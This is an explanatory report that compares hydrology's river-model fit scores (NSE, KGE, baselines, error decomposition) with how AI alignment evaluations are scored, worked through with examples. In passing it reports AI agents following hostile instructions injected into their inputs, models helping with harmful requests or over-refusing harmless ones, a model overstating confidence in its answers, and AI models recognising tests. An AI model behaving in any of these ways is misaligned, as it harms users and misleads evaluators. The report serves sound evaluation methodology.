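# What decades of argument over hydrological fit scores teach about choosing AI evaluation metrics

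## How river models and AI models are scored

Hydrologists use computer models to estimate a river's flow from rainfall records. Their most widely used score for these models, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), dates from 1970 and compares a model's errors with those from always guessing the river's average flow. People who test AI systems also reduce long records to short scores. In an alignment evaluation, they check whether a system behaves as its makers intend (honestly, safely and within its instructions), rather than how capable it is. They test it in a set of situations and report a failure rate or a grade. Both fields face the question of how much anyone can learn about a complicated system from one number.

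In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same daily flow record. One accounted for all its water, while the other sent 15% of the incoming water to a hidden sink and left that loss out of its output. On the NSE scale, where 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.97 and the second 0.93. The second model's score is good evidence that it reproduces this record, but no evidence that it handles water correctly. Because the researchers built the leak on purpose, the experiment shows that a high score and a large fault can occur together, but not how often they do in working models.

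The problem there is how a reader interprets 0.93. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* treats validity as a property of the interpretation people give a score, not of the test alone. Nash and Sutcliffe made a related distinction in *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models* (1970), the paper that introduced NSE. They wrote that a close match between computed and observed flow would probably be enough if the only aim were to forecast one particular river. Anyone who also wanted to understand how rain becomes flow, or to apply the model to a river without records, would need to know which parts of the model matter and how accurately the data determine its parameters.

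AI developers publish equally short verdicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, describes the model as "our most aligned model to date" on an automated behavioural audit. That verdict leaves out two findings reported in the same summary. In a surprising number of cases, the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, and it made slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor.

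### Scoring a river model

A rainfall–runoff model covers one catchment (or basin), the land area that drains to a single point on a river. Each day, the simplest kind adds rain to a store that represents the soil, subtracts what evaporates and releases some of the rest to the river. Other stores may represent snow and groundwater. The model produces a simulated hydrograph, a record of flow over time, which the modeller compares with the hydrograph from a river gauge. Many newer models replace the stores with neural networks, but modellers score them in the same way.

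Some of the parameters in such a model, such as how much water the soil of a whole valley can hold, are hard to measure. The modeller calibrates them by adjusting their values until the simulated flow scores best against the observed flow. Fitting by hand was subjective, so Nash and Sutcliffe took up an earlier suggestion to let a computer do it. The program changes a parameter, checks whether the error has fallen, and uses the result to choose its next step. They already recognised that when raising one parameter makes up for lowering another, many pairs of values give nearly the same error, so the data determine the combination but not the individual values.

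A model with adjustable parameters can also fit quirks of the years used to calibrate it. Modellers therefore hold back other years, called the evaluation period, and score the model on those too. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, did this for a set of Austrian basins. The evaluation score is the better guide to how the model will perform in use, though it covers only the weather in those years.

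The score itself starts from the mean squared error (MSE). Take the gap between simulated and observed flow on each day, square it, and average over all the days. Squaring stops a day that is too high from making up for a day that is too low, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. But MSE comes in awkward units and grows with the size of the river, so nobody can use it to compare a model of a mountain stream with a model of the Danube. Nash and Sutcliffe got round this by dividing by what they termed the "no model" value, the squared error of someone who predicts the average flow every day. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues:

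$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{s,t}-x_{o,t})^2$$

$$\text{NSE} = 1-\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{s,t}-x_{o,t})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{o,t}-\mu_o)^2} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_o^2}$$

Here $x_{s,t}$ and $x_{o,t}$ are the simulated and observed flows on day $t$, $n$ is the number of days, and $\mu_o$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are the mean and variance of the observed flow. The following example works through the arithmetic for an invented five-day flood, with flow in cubic metres per second.

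| Day | Observed flow | Simulated flow | Squared error of the model | Squared error of always guessing the mean (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 10 | 40 |

The model's squared errors add up to 10 (an MSE of 2) and those of the constant guess to 40, so NSE is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, meaning that the model's squared error is three quarters lower than the constant guess's. A worse constant, 7 every day, would have squared errors totalling 60 and an NSE of −0.5. *Inherent benchmark or not?* (Knoben, Freer and Woods, 2019) gives the usual reading, in which 1 is a perfect match, 0 means that the simulation explains no more than the mean flow does, and anything below 0 is worse than the mean. *HydroTuring* (Li and colleagues) notes that a widely cited guideline from 2007 sets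 the threshold for "very good" at 0.75. The simulation above is exactly at that threshold, although it misses a fifth of the flood peak and keeps the river high for a day too long.

All of this depends on the reference guess. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) argue that the vast majority of performance measures, especially those built on squared errors, mean little without a reference value. Hydrologists disagree about whether the mean flow is the right one.

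Nash and Sutcliffe meant their efficiency to help modellers decide whether each part added to a model was worth keeping. They advised starting with a simple model, calibrating it and measuring its efficiency, then adding one part, recalibrating, and checking how much of the remaining error the new part removed. Modern studies often cover hundreds of catchments, each with its own NSE, and need a single figure to summarise them. In one experiment, *Basin2Vec* (2026), a study of neural networks that learn compact numerical descriptions of catchments, takes the median score across 671 basins for each training run, then reports the mean and spread of those medians over three runs.

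### Scoring an AI system's behaviour

An alignment evaluation begins with test items, which may be single prompts or whole tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 sets of test items for agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools such as e-mail or a file system. One set, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases in which the material an agent reads contains a hostile instruction. Another, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule.

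The evaluator then runs each item several times, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt. Some variation remains even at the setting that should remove randomness, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Evaluators can grade an attempt with a fixed rule when the bad act leaves a trace. In InjecAgent, the rule is whether the agent called the attacker's tool. By that rule GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, failed 24% of the time, and 47% of the time when the attackers reinforced their prompts. Of the 40 benchmarks, 28 grade by rule. Where no rule captures the behaviour, evaluators use a judge, a model or person that grades the output when no answer key exists. Seven benchmarks use a language model as judge, four combine rules with a model,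 and one uses rubrics that people wrote for each task. Model judges have known biases, including one toward longer outputs, which Li, Fung and colleagues estimate inflates scores by about 15%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check a model judge against human grades on a representative sample.

The evaluator then has to turn the grades into a score, and readers of the final figure seldom see the choices this involves. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at each of five scenarios. Three scenarios test honesty towards the user, and the model fails 0, 0 and 6 of its attempts at them. Two test whether it stays within its permissions, and it fails one attempt at each. The failure rate is 20% for honesty and 10% for permissions, and the average over the two categories is 15%. If a scenario counts as failed only when most attempts at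 it fail, one of the three honesty scenarios fails and neither permissions scenario does, so the average is 17%. If one failed attempt is enough, one honesty scenario and both permissions scenarios fail, and the average is 67%.

All three figures describe the same fifty transcripts. The Network's guide recommends a mean for typical behaviour and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. An evaluator worried about an act that could do great damage even once has good reason to look at the 67%.

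The Network wrote that guide mainly for capability tests and explicitly excluded "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most alignment evaluations are propensity evaluations. They can use the same sequence of items, repeated attempts, grading and averaging, but deciding what counts as a failure is harder because correct behaviour rarely means matching a set answer.

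Some developers report a final grade instead of a rate. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives Claude Mythos Preview about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better (with NSE, higher is better). Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior". This describes a difference between two aggregate scores, and readers can't tell from that phrase alone which kinds of misconduct became more common.

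### Where the two line up

*AQUAH* (2025) uses both kinds of scoring. It describes a system of AI agents that runs a hydrological model and writes a report on the result. The researchers scored the simulated flow with NSE and four other statistics. No gauge could score the written reports, so a language model and a team of hydrologists, who marked blind, graded them using the same four-part rubric. A river model's score depends on instrument measurements, whereas an alignment score often depends on someone's reading of a transcript.

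| River modelling | Alignment evaluation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A day in the flow record | A test item | Weather supplies the days; evaluators write or choose the items |
| A catchment | A benchmark, or one category within it | A catchment has physical borders; a category is a decision |
| Observed flow | Intended behaviour | A gauge measures flow; a rule or a judge stands in for intention |
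| Simulated flow | The model's answers or actions | A simple river model gives the same flow each time it runs; a language model varies |
| Squared error on one day | Failure, or grade, on one attempt | Flow errors have a size and a direction; many failure counts have neither |
| Calibration period | Training data, and the items used for tuning the test | Evaluators tune prompts and settings as well as the model |
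| Evaluation period | Held-back test items | Test items can leak into training data |
| Median NSE over catchments | Average failure rate over categories | Each NSE already contains a comparison with the mean flow; a raw failure rate contains none |

The rows on calibration and evaluation are the closest match in principle. The Network advises evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on one part of the items, typically 70–80%, and to report results only from the rest. It ranks the failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. A hydrologist who reported only the calibration score would be making much the same mistake. But the hydrologist adjusts the model to fit the river, while the evaluator adjusts the test to draw out what the model can do. The AI model's own calibration happened earlier, in training, and if the training data included benchmark questions,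 the score will overstate the model's ability.

Comparing hydrological fit scores with alignment evaluations in this way is an inference, and nobody in either field appears to have done it before. The nearest link goes in the opposite direction. *HydroTuring* takes a method for testing language software, in which the tester changes one input and checks how the output responds, and applies it to river models. The inference rests on the arithmetic the two fields share, since both reduce many separate comparisons to one summary. That similarity can suggest where an AI score might mislead, but showing that it does requires evidence about AI evaluations, especially because an AI model can sometimes recognise a test and a river model cannot. Hydrologists do have longer experience with such scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards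 agency NIST that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

Hydrologists and AI evaluators often use "benchmark" to mean different things. Knoben and colleagues use it for a predictor, such as the mean flow, that a model ought to beat. AI evaluators use it for a test set. *HydroTuring* is a benchmark in this second sense, so both meanings now appear in the hydrological literature. In this report, a baseline is a simple predictor or policy against which people compare a model's score, and a benchmark is an AI test set together with its scoring rule. The "no model" value of 1970 is therefore a baseline.

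## The baseline that a score is measured against

A model with an NSE of 0 predicts flow only as well as the mean flow does, so how much a positive score is worth depends on the river. *Do Nash values have value?* (Schaefli and Gupta, 2007) contrasts two kinds of river. Some fluctuate around a fairly constant level, so the mean is a decent guess and a model gets a high score only by reproducing the small rises and falls. Others run low every winter and high every summer, so the mean is wrong for most of the year, and a model that follows the seasons can score well even if it misses every storm.

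Their example is a set of high mountain catchments with a strong yearly cycle. In an earlier study of these catchments, trying random values for seven model parameters was enough to get an NSE above 0.9. The researchers then tried a much simpler predictor, the average flow for each calendar day. Its prediction for 1 June is the mean flow across every 1 June on record. This predictor uses no rain or temperature data and no physics, and it reached an NSE of 0.85.

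Schaefli and Gupta compare the calibrated model with calendar averages on three of these Alpine rivers. The model's scores were similar, at 0.94 on the Rhone, 0.92 on the Lonza and 0.90 on the Drance, but the calendar averages scored 0.83, 0.72 and 0.84. The model therefore improved on the averages a good deal on the Lonza and rather little on the Drance.

A river that responds mainly to rain needs a different baseline, because its flow on 1 June in one year is a poor guide to its flow on 1 June in the next. For such rivers, Schaefli and Gupta take the daily rainfall, multiply it by the average fraction of rain that ends up in the river, delay it by a day or more and smooth it with a moving average. This baseline rises and falls with the rain but does not model soil, evaporation or groundwater. Modellers like to show plots in which simulated flow rises and falls with observed flow. Most of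 that movement comes from the rain, and the baseline gives an idea of how much.

To measure a model's lead over any baseline, they put the baseline's errors where NSE has those of the mean flow. With $x_{b,t}$ for the baseline's flow on day $t$ and $\text{NSE}_b$ for the baseline's own NSE, the benchmark efficiency (BE) is:

$$\text{BE} = 1-\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{s,t}-x_{o,t})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{b,t}-x_{o,t})^2} = \frac{\text{NSE}-\text{NSE}_b}{1-\text{NSE}_b}$$

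For the Leaf River in Mississippi in 1948 the model scored 0.87 and the smoothed rain 0.54, so BE is (0.87 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.72. Schaefli and Gupta report two more cases with exactly the same NSE:

| River and period | NSE of the model | NSE of the smoothed rain | BE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, 1948 (calibration) | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, Switzerland, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

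The Leaf River model scored as well on NSE in 1978 as in 1948, the year used to calibrate it, but it did considerably worse against the baseline. The baseline's delay and smoothing differ between the two years, which suggests that Schaefli and Gupta refitted it to 1978. The model kept its 1948 parameters, so the comparison is a little harsh on it.

### The mean flow on a different scale

Many hydrologists now use the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2009. It combines the correlation $r$ between simulated and observed flow, the ratio α of their standard deviations and the ratio β of their means:

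$$\text{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2}$$

A perfect simulation has 1 for all three and a KGE of 1. It is tempting to assume that 0 again marks the mean flow. Knoben and colleagues worked out what the mean flow really scores. A constant prediction equal to the observed mean has the right average, so β = 1. It never varies, so α = 0. Its correlation with the observations is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. Knoben and colleagues set it to 0 on the reasoning that a flat line bears no relation to the river's fluctuations. That gives:

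$$\text{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(0-1)^2+(0-1)^2+(1-1)^2} = 1-\sqrt{2} \approx -0.41$$

A model with a KGE of −0.2 does better than predicting the mean flow, but Knoben and colleagues found several papers that treated zero as the dividing line. One counted a model as successful only in catchments where its KGE was positive, and another, by Knoben, left negative values off its maps.

They also created a "simulation" for three American rivers by adding a constant amount of water to each day's observed flow, so it had perfect timing and variability but too much water. They used the midpoint between the mean flow's score and a perfect score as the cut-off, which is 0.5 for NSE and about 0.3 for KGE.

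| Standard deviation of the river's flow, divided by its mean | Excess water, as a share of mean flow | NSE | KGE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 | Passes on KGE only |
| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 | Passes on both |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 | Passes on NSE only |

In the table, $r$ and α are both 1, so KGE is one minus the excess for every river. NSE divides the squared excess by the river's variance, so it equals 1 − (excess ÷ variability)². On the steadiest river that is 1 − (0.39/0.28)², which is well below zero. On the most variable one it is 1 − (0.97/5.00)², or 0.96, for a simulation with almost twice the water it should have. The same kind of mistake can therefore get a good or bad NSE depending on how much the river varies, and a hydrologist who judges KGE by what counts as a "good" NSE will misread both. Knoben and colleagues called their own midpoint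 cut-offs "decidedly poor practice". They conclude that because KGE has no built-in baseline, anyone who uses it has to specify one.

### What a skill score hides

Once someone has named a baseline, they can put any score with a maximum of 1 on a common scale:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{model}}-\text{score}_{\text{baseline}}}{1-\text{score}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of 0 means the model does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. BE is this formula applied to NSE, and NSE is the same idea applied to squared error, with the mean flow as the baseline.

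Knoben and colleagues recommend naming baselines, but they warn that this rescaling loses information. If a baseline already has a KGE of 0.99, a model with a skill of 0.5 raises the KGE by only 0.005, which may make no practical difference. The same skill could be a large gain over a poor baseline. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the modeller also reports the baseline's KGE. The rescaling also makes errors harder to interpret. If a simulation has the right timing and variability, a KGE of 0.95 means its total flow is off by 5%, but a skill of 0.95 can't be read this way.

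### Fixed thresholds

Many modellers skip baselines and compare their score with a fixed table. The most influential table comes from *Model Evaluation Guidelines for Systematic Quantification of Accuracy in Watershed Simulations* (Moriasi, Arnold and colleagues, 2007). It rates an NSE above 0.50 as satisfactory, above 0.65 as good and above 0.75 as very good, and it also sets limits on total bias. The invented flood simulation in the previous section just reached the 0.75 threshold.

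Moriasi and colleagues proposed their ratings because the US Department of Agriculture wanted to use models to estimate the environmental benefits of its conservation programmes, and modellers had no agreed standard. The earlier ratings they collected contradicted each other. An NSE of 0.68 was "very good" by a rule from 2000, "satisfactory" by one from 1999 and "poor" by another from the same year, while a rule from 1983 required more than 0.80 for "satisfactory". Their own thresholds were for monthly flow, and they told modellers to make them stricter or looser depending on the quality of the data, the time step and the purpose. They also recommended looking at the plotted hydrographs first. People often quote the thresholds without these conditions.

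The table gives odd results for the Alpine rivers. It would rate calendar averages of daily flow on the Rhone and the Drance "very good", though it was not written for daily flow. Vis, Lewis and van Meerveld (2018), in *The goodness-of-fit myth in hydrological modelling*, made the general point that an efficiency of 0.8 can indicate a good or a poor simulation, depending on the best score anyone could achieve in that catchment and the score that weather patterns would give almost any model.

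Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, estimated both limits for more than 6,000 catchments in 13 datasets. They used HBV, a standard model that represents snow, soil and groundwater as stores and has 13 adjustable parameters. For the lower baseline, they ran the model with 1,000 random parameter sets and averaged the simulated hydrographs, so the baseline was not tuned to the river. For the upper baseline, they calibrated the model to each catchment ten times and kept the best score.

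| NSE | One catchment in ten is below | Median | One catchment in ten is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned (lower baseline) | −1.31 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Calibrated (upper baseline) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In at least a tenth of the catchments, then, a model that had not been fitted to the river passed the "very good" mark, and in wet or snowy regions some reached 0.8 or more. In a tenth of the catchments, the calibrated score was below 0.43, short of "satisfactory". Wet catchments score higher because rainfall largely determines the flow, while in dry ones evaporation takes a bigger share and small errors matter more. The uncalibrated scores also benefit from averaging the hydrographs of a thousand untuned models. By NSE, the averaged hydrograph did better than the typical single run in 99% of catchments.

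Seibert and colleagues suggest placing a model's score between the two baselines. Neither baseline is absolute, since another model can exceed the upper one, and the rescaled score becomes unrealistically large where the two are close together. They also accept fixed thresholds for checking whether a model is fit for a particular job, such as simulating flood peaks. *Establishing performance criteria for evaluating watershed-scale sediment and nutrient models*, a later survey, defends thresholds on similar grounds, since people who use these models to allocate money have to decide when one is good enough. The two positions are compatible because a baseline shows whether the model contributed anything, while a threshold shows whether the remaining error is acceptable.

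The two judgements can differ, since a model may beat every simple rival and still be too inaccurate to use.

The choice of baseline matters for forecasts too. In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015) tried 23 baselines on the European Flood Awareness System, which warns of floods up to 15 days ahead. The system's operators had been comparing its forecasts with long-term average flow. Forecasts beat that average so easily that the comparison produced what the researchers called "naïve skill". The most useful baseline overall came from running the same river model on the latest observed rain and temperature instead of a weather forecast. The researchers also surveyed 120 papers on such forecasts and found that 19% named no baseline and another 28% only compared plots by eye.

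### Seventeen simple rules against the National Water Model

In *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) tested the National Water Model, which produces official flow forecasts for about 3.4 million stretches of river in the United States, against 17 simple baselines. They compared daily averages of the model's simulated flow for 1980–2022 with observed flow in about 4,900 basins. The model's developers had calibrated it in 1,365 lightly regulated basins, using KGE and the five years from October 2016. The other basins, which this section calls uncalibrated, used parameter values from elsewhere.

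The 17 baselines fall into three groups. Some are statistics of past flow, such as the mean or the calendar-day average, and others multiply rainfall by the usual ratio of flow to rain. The most elaborate are models with one or two parameters, including the smoothed rain of Schaefli and Gupta. The researchers set up all the baselines on the same five years and scored them on the rest of the record. In each basin, they compared the National Water Model with the baseline that had the highest KGE there. They also resampled the years and counted a difference as clear when the two ranges of plausible scores did not overlap.

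| | Calibrated basins | Uncalibrated basins |
|---|---|---|
| National Water Model ahead, by KGE | About 70% | About 50% |
| Best baseline ahead, by KGE | About 30% | Almost 50% |
| National Water Model ahead, by NSE | 79.3% | 63.4% |

In the calibrated basins, about three quarters of the model's leads and about 60% of the baselines' leads were clear. In the uncalibrated basins, just under three quarters of the leads on each side were clear. The researchers were surprised that the model did better by NSE, because its developers had tuned it on KGE. Their preliminary explanation is that the baselines get the total volume of water right but its timing wrong, and NSE gives timing errors more weight.

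These figures are easy to overstate. No single baseline matched the model across the country, and the model reached high scores much more often than any of them. The baseline compared with the model in each basin was the best of 17, chosen using the same years on which the two were compared, which favours the baselines. In the uncalibrated basins, the baselines also had the advantage of each basin's own gauge data, while the model used borrowed parameters. Most of these baselines can't be used on a river without a gauge. Forecasters use the model mainly for flood peaks on a scale of hours, which daily averages smooth out.

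The model's lowest scores are in the dry centre and southwest, so someone looking only at the scores would try to improve it there. The comparison showed that the baselines also beat the model in the Appalachians and central Florida. Gründemann and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including errors in the rainfall data and the model's treatment of reservoirs, since it includes more than 5,000 reservoirs but none of the rules people use to operate them.

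### Baselines for an alignment score

Like KGE, a raw accuracy or refusal rate has no built-in baseline. By analogy with hydrology, an evaluator can choose one and apply the same skill formula. Suppose a test has 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and a model is right when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. Always refusing scores 90%, and always complying scores 10%. A model that scores 92% has a skill of (92 − 90)/(100 − 90) = 0.2 over always refusing. If half the prompts were harmful, always refusing would score 50%, and the same 92% would give a skill of 0.84.

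As with river models, two AI models can have the same skill score and behave very differently. One model could reach 92% accuracy by refusing all 900 harmful prompts and answering only 20 of the 100 harmless ones. Another could reach 92% by refusing 830 harmful prompts and answering 90 harmless ones. Both have a skill of 0.2. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is 60% for the first model and 91% for the second, and 50% for a model that always refuses or always answers. But it gives the 100 harmless prompts as much total weight as the 900 harmful ones, and the model with 91% helped with 70 harmful requests. A developer who worries most about those requests might still prefer the model with 60%.

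The small gaps that Knoben warns about can matter in AI evaluation. If a baseline is right on 99% of harmful prompts and a model on 99.5%, the skill is again 0.5 for a gain of half a percentage point. A gain that small hardly matters when predicting a river's flow, but for a system that receives a million harmful requests, it means 5,000 fewer harmful answers.

Each baseline checks a different cheap explanation for a good score:

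| Baseline | Explanation that it checks | Nearest counterpart for rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | The test contains mostly harmful prompts | The mean flow |
| Always comply | The test contains mostly harmless prompts | The mean flow |
| A classifier that sees only surface cues | Certain words or formats give the answer away | Smoothed rain |
| The previous model | The score was already this high | An earlier version of the same model |
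| People | The answer key is itself uncertain | The calibrated upper baseline |
| General capability alone | More capable models score higher on everything | None that is close |

Always giving the same answer scores well on at least one published test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a set of 571 records of AI agents at work. A model must label each record as safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" therefore gives a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Of 21 models from 2024 and 2025, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe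 ones to some degree.

OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records. Its F1 was 0.702, which the skill formula converts to a skill of 0.04 over the constant answer, while its balanced accuracy was 0.76, a skill of 0.52. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% of the safe records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so it was close to giving the constant answer. Those two figures imply an F1 of about 0.70, about the same as o3-mini's.

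On tests of action, the counterpart of always refusing is an agent that gets nothing done. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the safest of 18 models by this measure was the same Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the weakest on graduate-level science questions. A developer can't tell from its score whether it declined the tasks or tried and failed. Li, Fung and colleagues count 24 of their 40 agent benchmarks as scoring only safety. An agent that does nothing should do well on many of these, because they don't measure useful work.

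Some test designers have begun to include baselines. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), which tests how agents behave when they are allowed to see only part of the evidence, includes four simple policies. The first answers from the visible evidence without mentioning the gap, and fails badly in all three families of tasks. The second always answers but adds an incomplete warning, and scores in the middle. The third stops when the rules require it and otherwise reports the gap in full. The fourth is a perfect reference that serves as an upper baseline. The paper concludes that the test does not reward trivial refusal, but none of the four policies always refuses. Adding one that does would test that conclusion directly.

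Another remedy is to add a second test on which refusing is the mistake. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Models that ranked high on refusing harmful requests strongly tended to rank low on the tests for over-refusal. So a high refusal score on its own is weak evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

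The surface-cue baseline is the most similar to smoothed rain, because both show how much of a score comes straight from the input. An evaluator would train a small classifier on features such as single words or prompt length, then test it on held-out items. If it scores 88% where a model scores 92%, the items may be a poor test of whether the model weighs the harm in a request. In a related result, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than a shared claim to measure the same concept. A shared model judge had a particularly strong effect.

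Comparing a model with its predecessor shows how the score changed, but not how good either model is. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression, for example, which could mean a small drop from a poor predecessor or from an excellent one. A comparison with human performance helps with that. Suppose careful people agree with the answer key on 96% of the 1,000 prompts in the invented test. A model that scores 92% has then covered a third of the distance from always refusing to human performance, but only a fifth of the distance to a perfect score. As with the calibrated river model, a model can score above this upper baseline, which also depends on which people the evaluator asks.

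### Capability as a baseline

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argued that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, so a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Desai and colleagues examined this with more benchmarks and more kinds of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks, some because models barely differed on them and some because of formatting problems, and compared rankings on the remaining 48. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strong but negative. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

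BBQ, a test for social bias, shows how this can happen. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, with "not answerable" as the correct choice. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. (A policy of always choosing "not answerable" would also get this item right.)

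A safety test isn't worthless just because its scores correlate with capability. More capable models may really be less biased, and Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement among safety tests could reflect the variety of things that people call safety. Safety scores can also fall as capability rises, for good reason. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that evaluators may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. Evaluators who use capability as a baseline therefore need to state whether they expect safety scores to rise or fall with it, which was never necessary with the mean flow.

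Wang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of capability by adjusting for models' ranks on two knowledge tests, then checked what the safety scores could still predict. On R-Judge, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, while the share of safe records correctly passed had a correlation of 0.16. After the adjustment, none of the three safety scores they examined had a detectable link with success at ordinary tasks, though the sample was too small to rule one out. AgentHarm still predicted how well models resisted a separate set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. The adjusted correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak set both measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was likely. The adjustment also covered only knowledge, so an agent's skill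 with tools could account for part of the remaining correlation.

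## Splitting an error into bias, variability and timing

Comparing a model with a baseline shows how much the model contributed, but not what errors remain. Two simulations of a river can have the same NSE when one has too much water all year and the other has every flood arriving a day late. A modeller might look for the first fault in evaporation and the second in how fast the model's stores release water. Gupta and colleagues showed how to tell such errors apart by splitting NSE into parts. Hydrologists know their paper best for KGE, a by-product of that work.

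### One squared error in three parts

The simulated flow on any day is the simulated mean plus a deviation from it, and the same holds for the observed flow. So each day's error is the gap between the two means plus the gap between the two deviations. Square that and average it over all days, and the cross terms drop out, because deviations from a mean average to zero. What remains is the squared gap between the means, the two variances, and a term for how closely the deviations move together:

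$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_s-\mu_o)^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_o^2-2r\sigma_s\sigma_o$$

Here μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation and $r$ the correlation, with $s$ for simulated and $o$ for observed flow. Dividing by $\sigma_o^2$ and subtracting the result from 1 turns this into NSE:

$$\text{NSE} = 2\alpha r-\alpha^2-\beta_n^2, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_o}, \qquad \beta_n=\frac{\mu_s-\mu_o}{\sigma_o}$$

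NSE and KGE use the same variability ratio, α, but different bias terms. In NSE, $\beta_n$ is the difference between the simulated and observed means divided by the standard deviation of the observed flow, while KGE uses the ratio of the means, β. In a perfect simulation, $r$ and α are 1 and $\beta_n$ is 0, so NSE is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

Rearranging the variances in the first equation gives a form that is easier to read as a diagnosis:

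$$\text{MSE} = 2\sigma_s\sigma_o(1-r)+(\sigma_s-\sigma_o)^2+(\mu_s-\mu_o)^2$$

None of the three terms can be negative, so a modeller can work out what share of the error each one accounts for. They measure errors of timing and shape, errors in how widely the flow swings, and errors in the total amount of water. For the invented five-day flood with an NSE of 0.75, the split is:

| Kind of error | Calculation | Squared error | Share |
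|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and shape | 2 × 2.53 × 2.83 × (1 − 0.866) | 1.91 | 96% |
| Variability | (2.53 − 2.83)² | 0.09 | 4% |
| Bias | (5 − 5)² | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 2.00 | 100% |

That simulation had the right amount of water and almost the right spread. Nearly all its error came from timing, because it kept the river high for a day too long. A modeller who saw only the 0.75 might waste effort by adjusting evaporation first.

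The simulation in the previous section with almost twice the right amount of water scored 0.96 because the river's large standard deviation made $\beta_n$ small. Gupta and colleagues compare this to using a combined score with a low weight on bias, except that the weight depends on the river's variability instead of the modeller's choice. They also object to the common habit of treating simulations with the same NSE as indistinguishable, since their three components may be quite different. They advise reporting the components along with the score.

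### Why tuning to NSE flattens floods

Suppose a model's correlation and bias are fixed and the modeller can only change how widely its flow swings. The derivative of NSE with respect to α is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NSE}}{\partial\alpha} = 2r-2\alpha$$

which is zero when α = $r$. The second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum. An older version of the split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1988, makes the same point without calculus:

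$$\text{NSE} = r^2-(\alpha-r)^2-\beta_n^2$$

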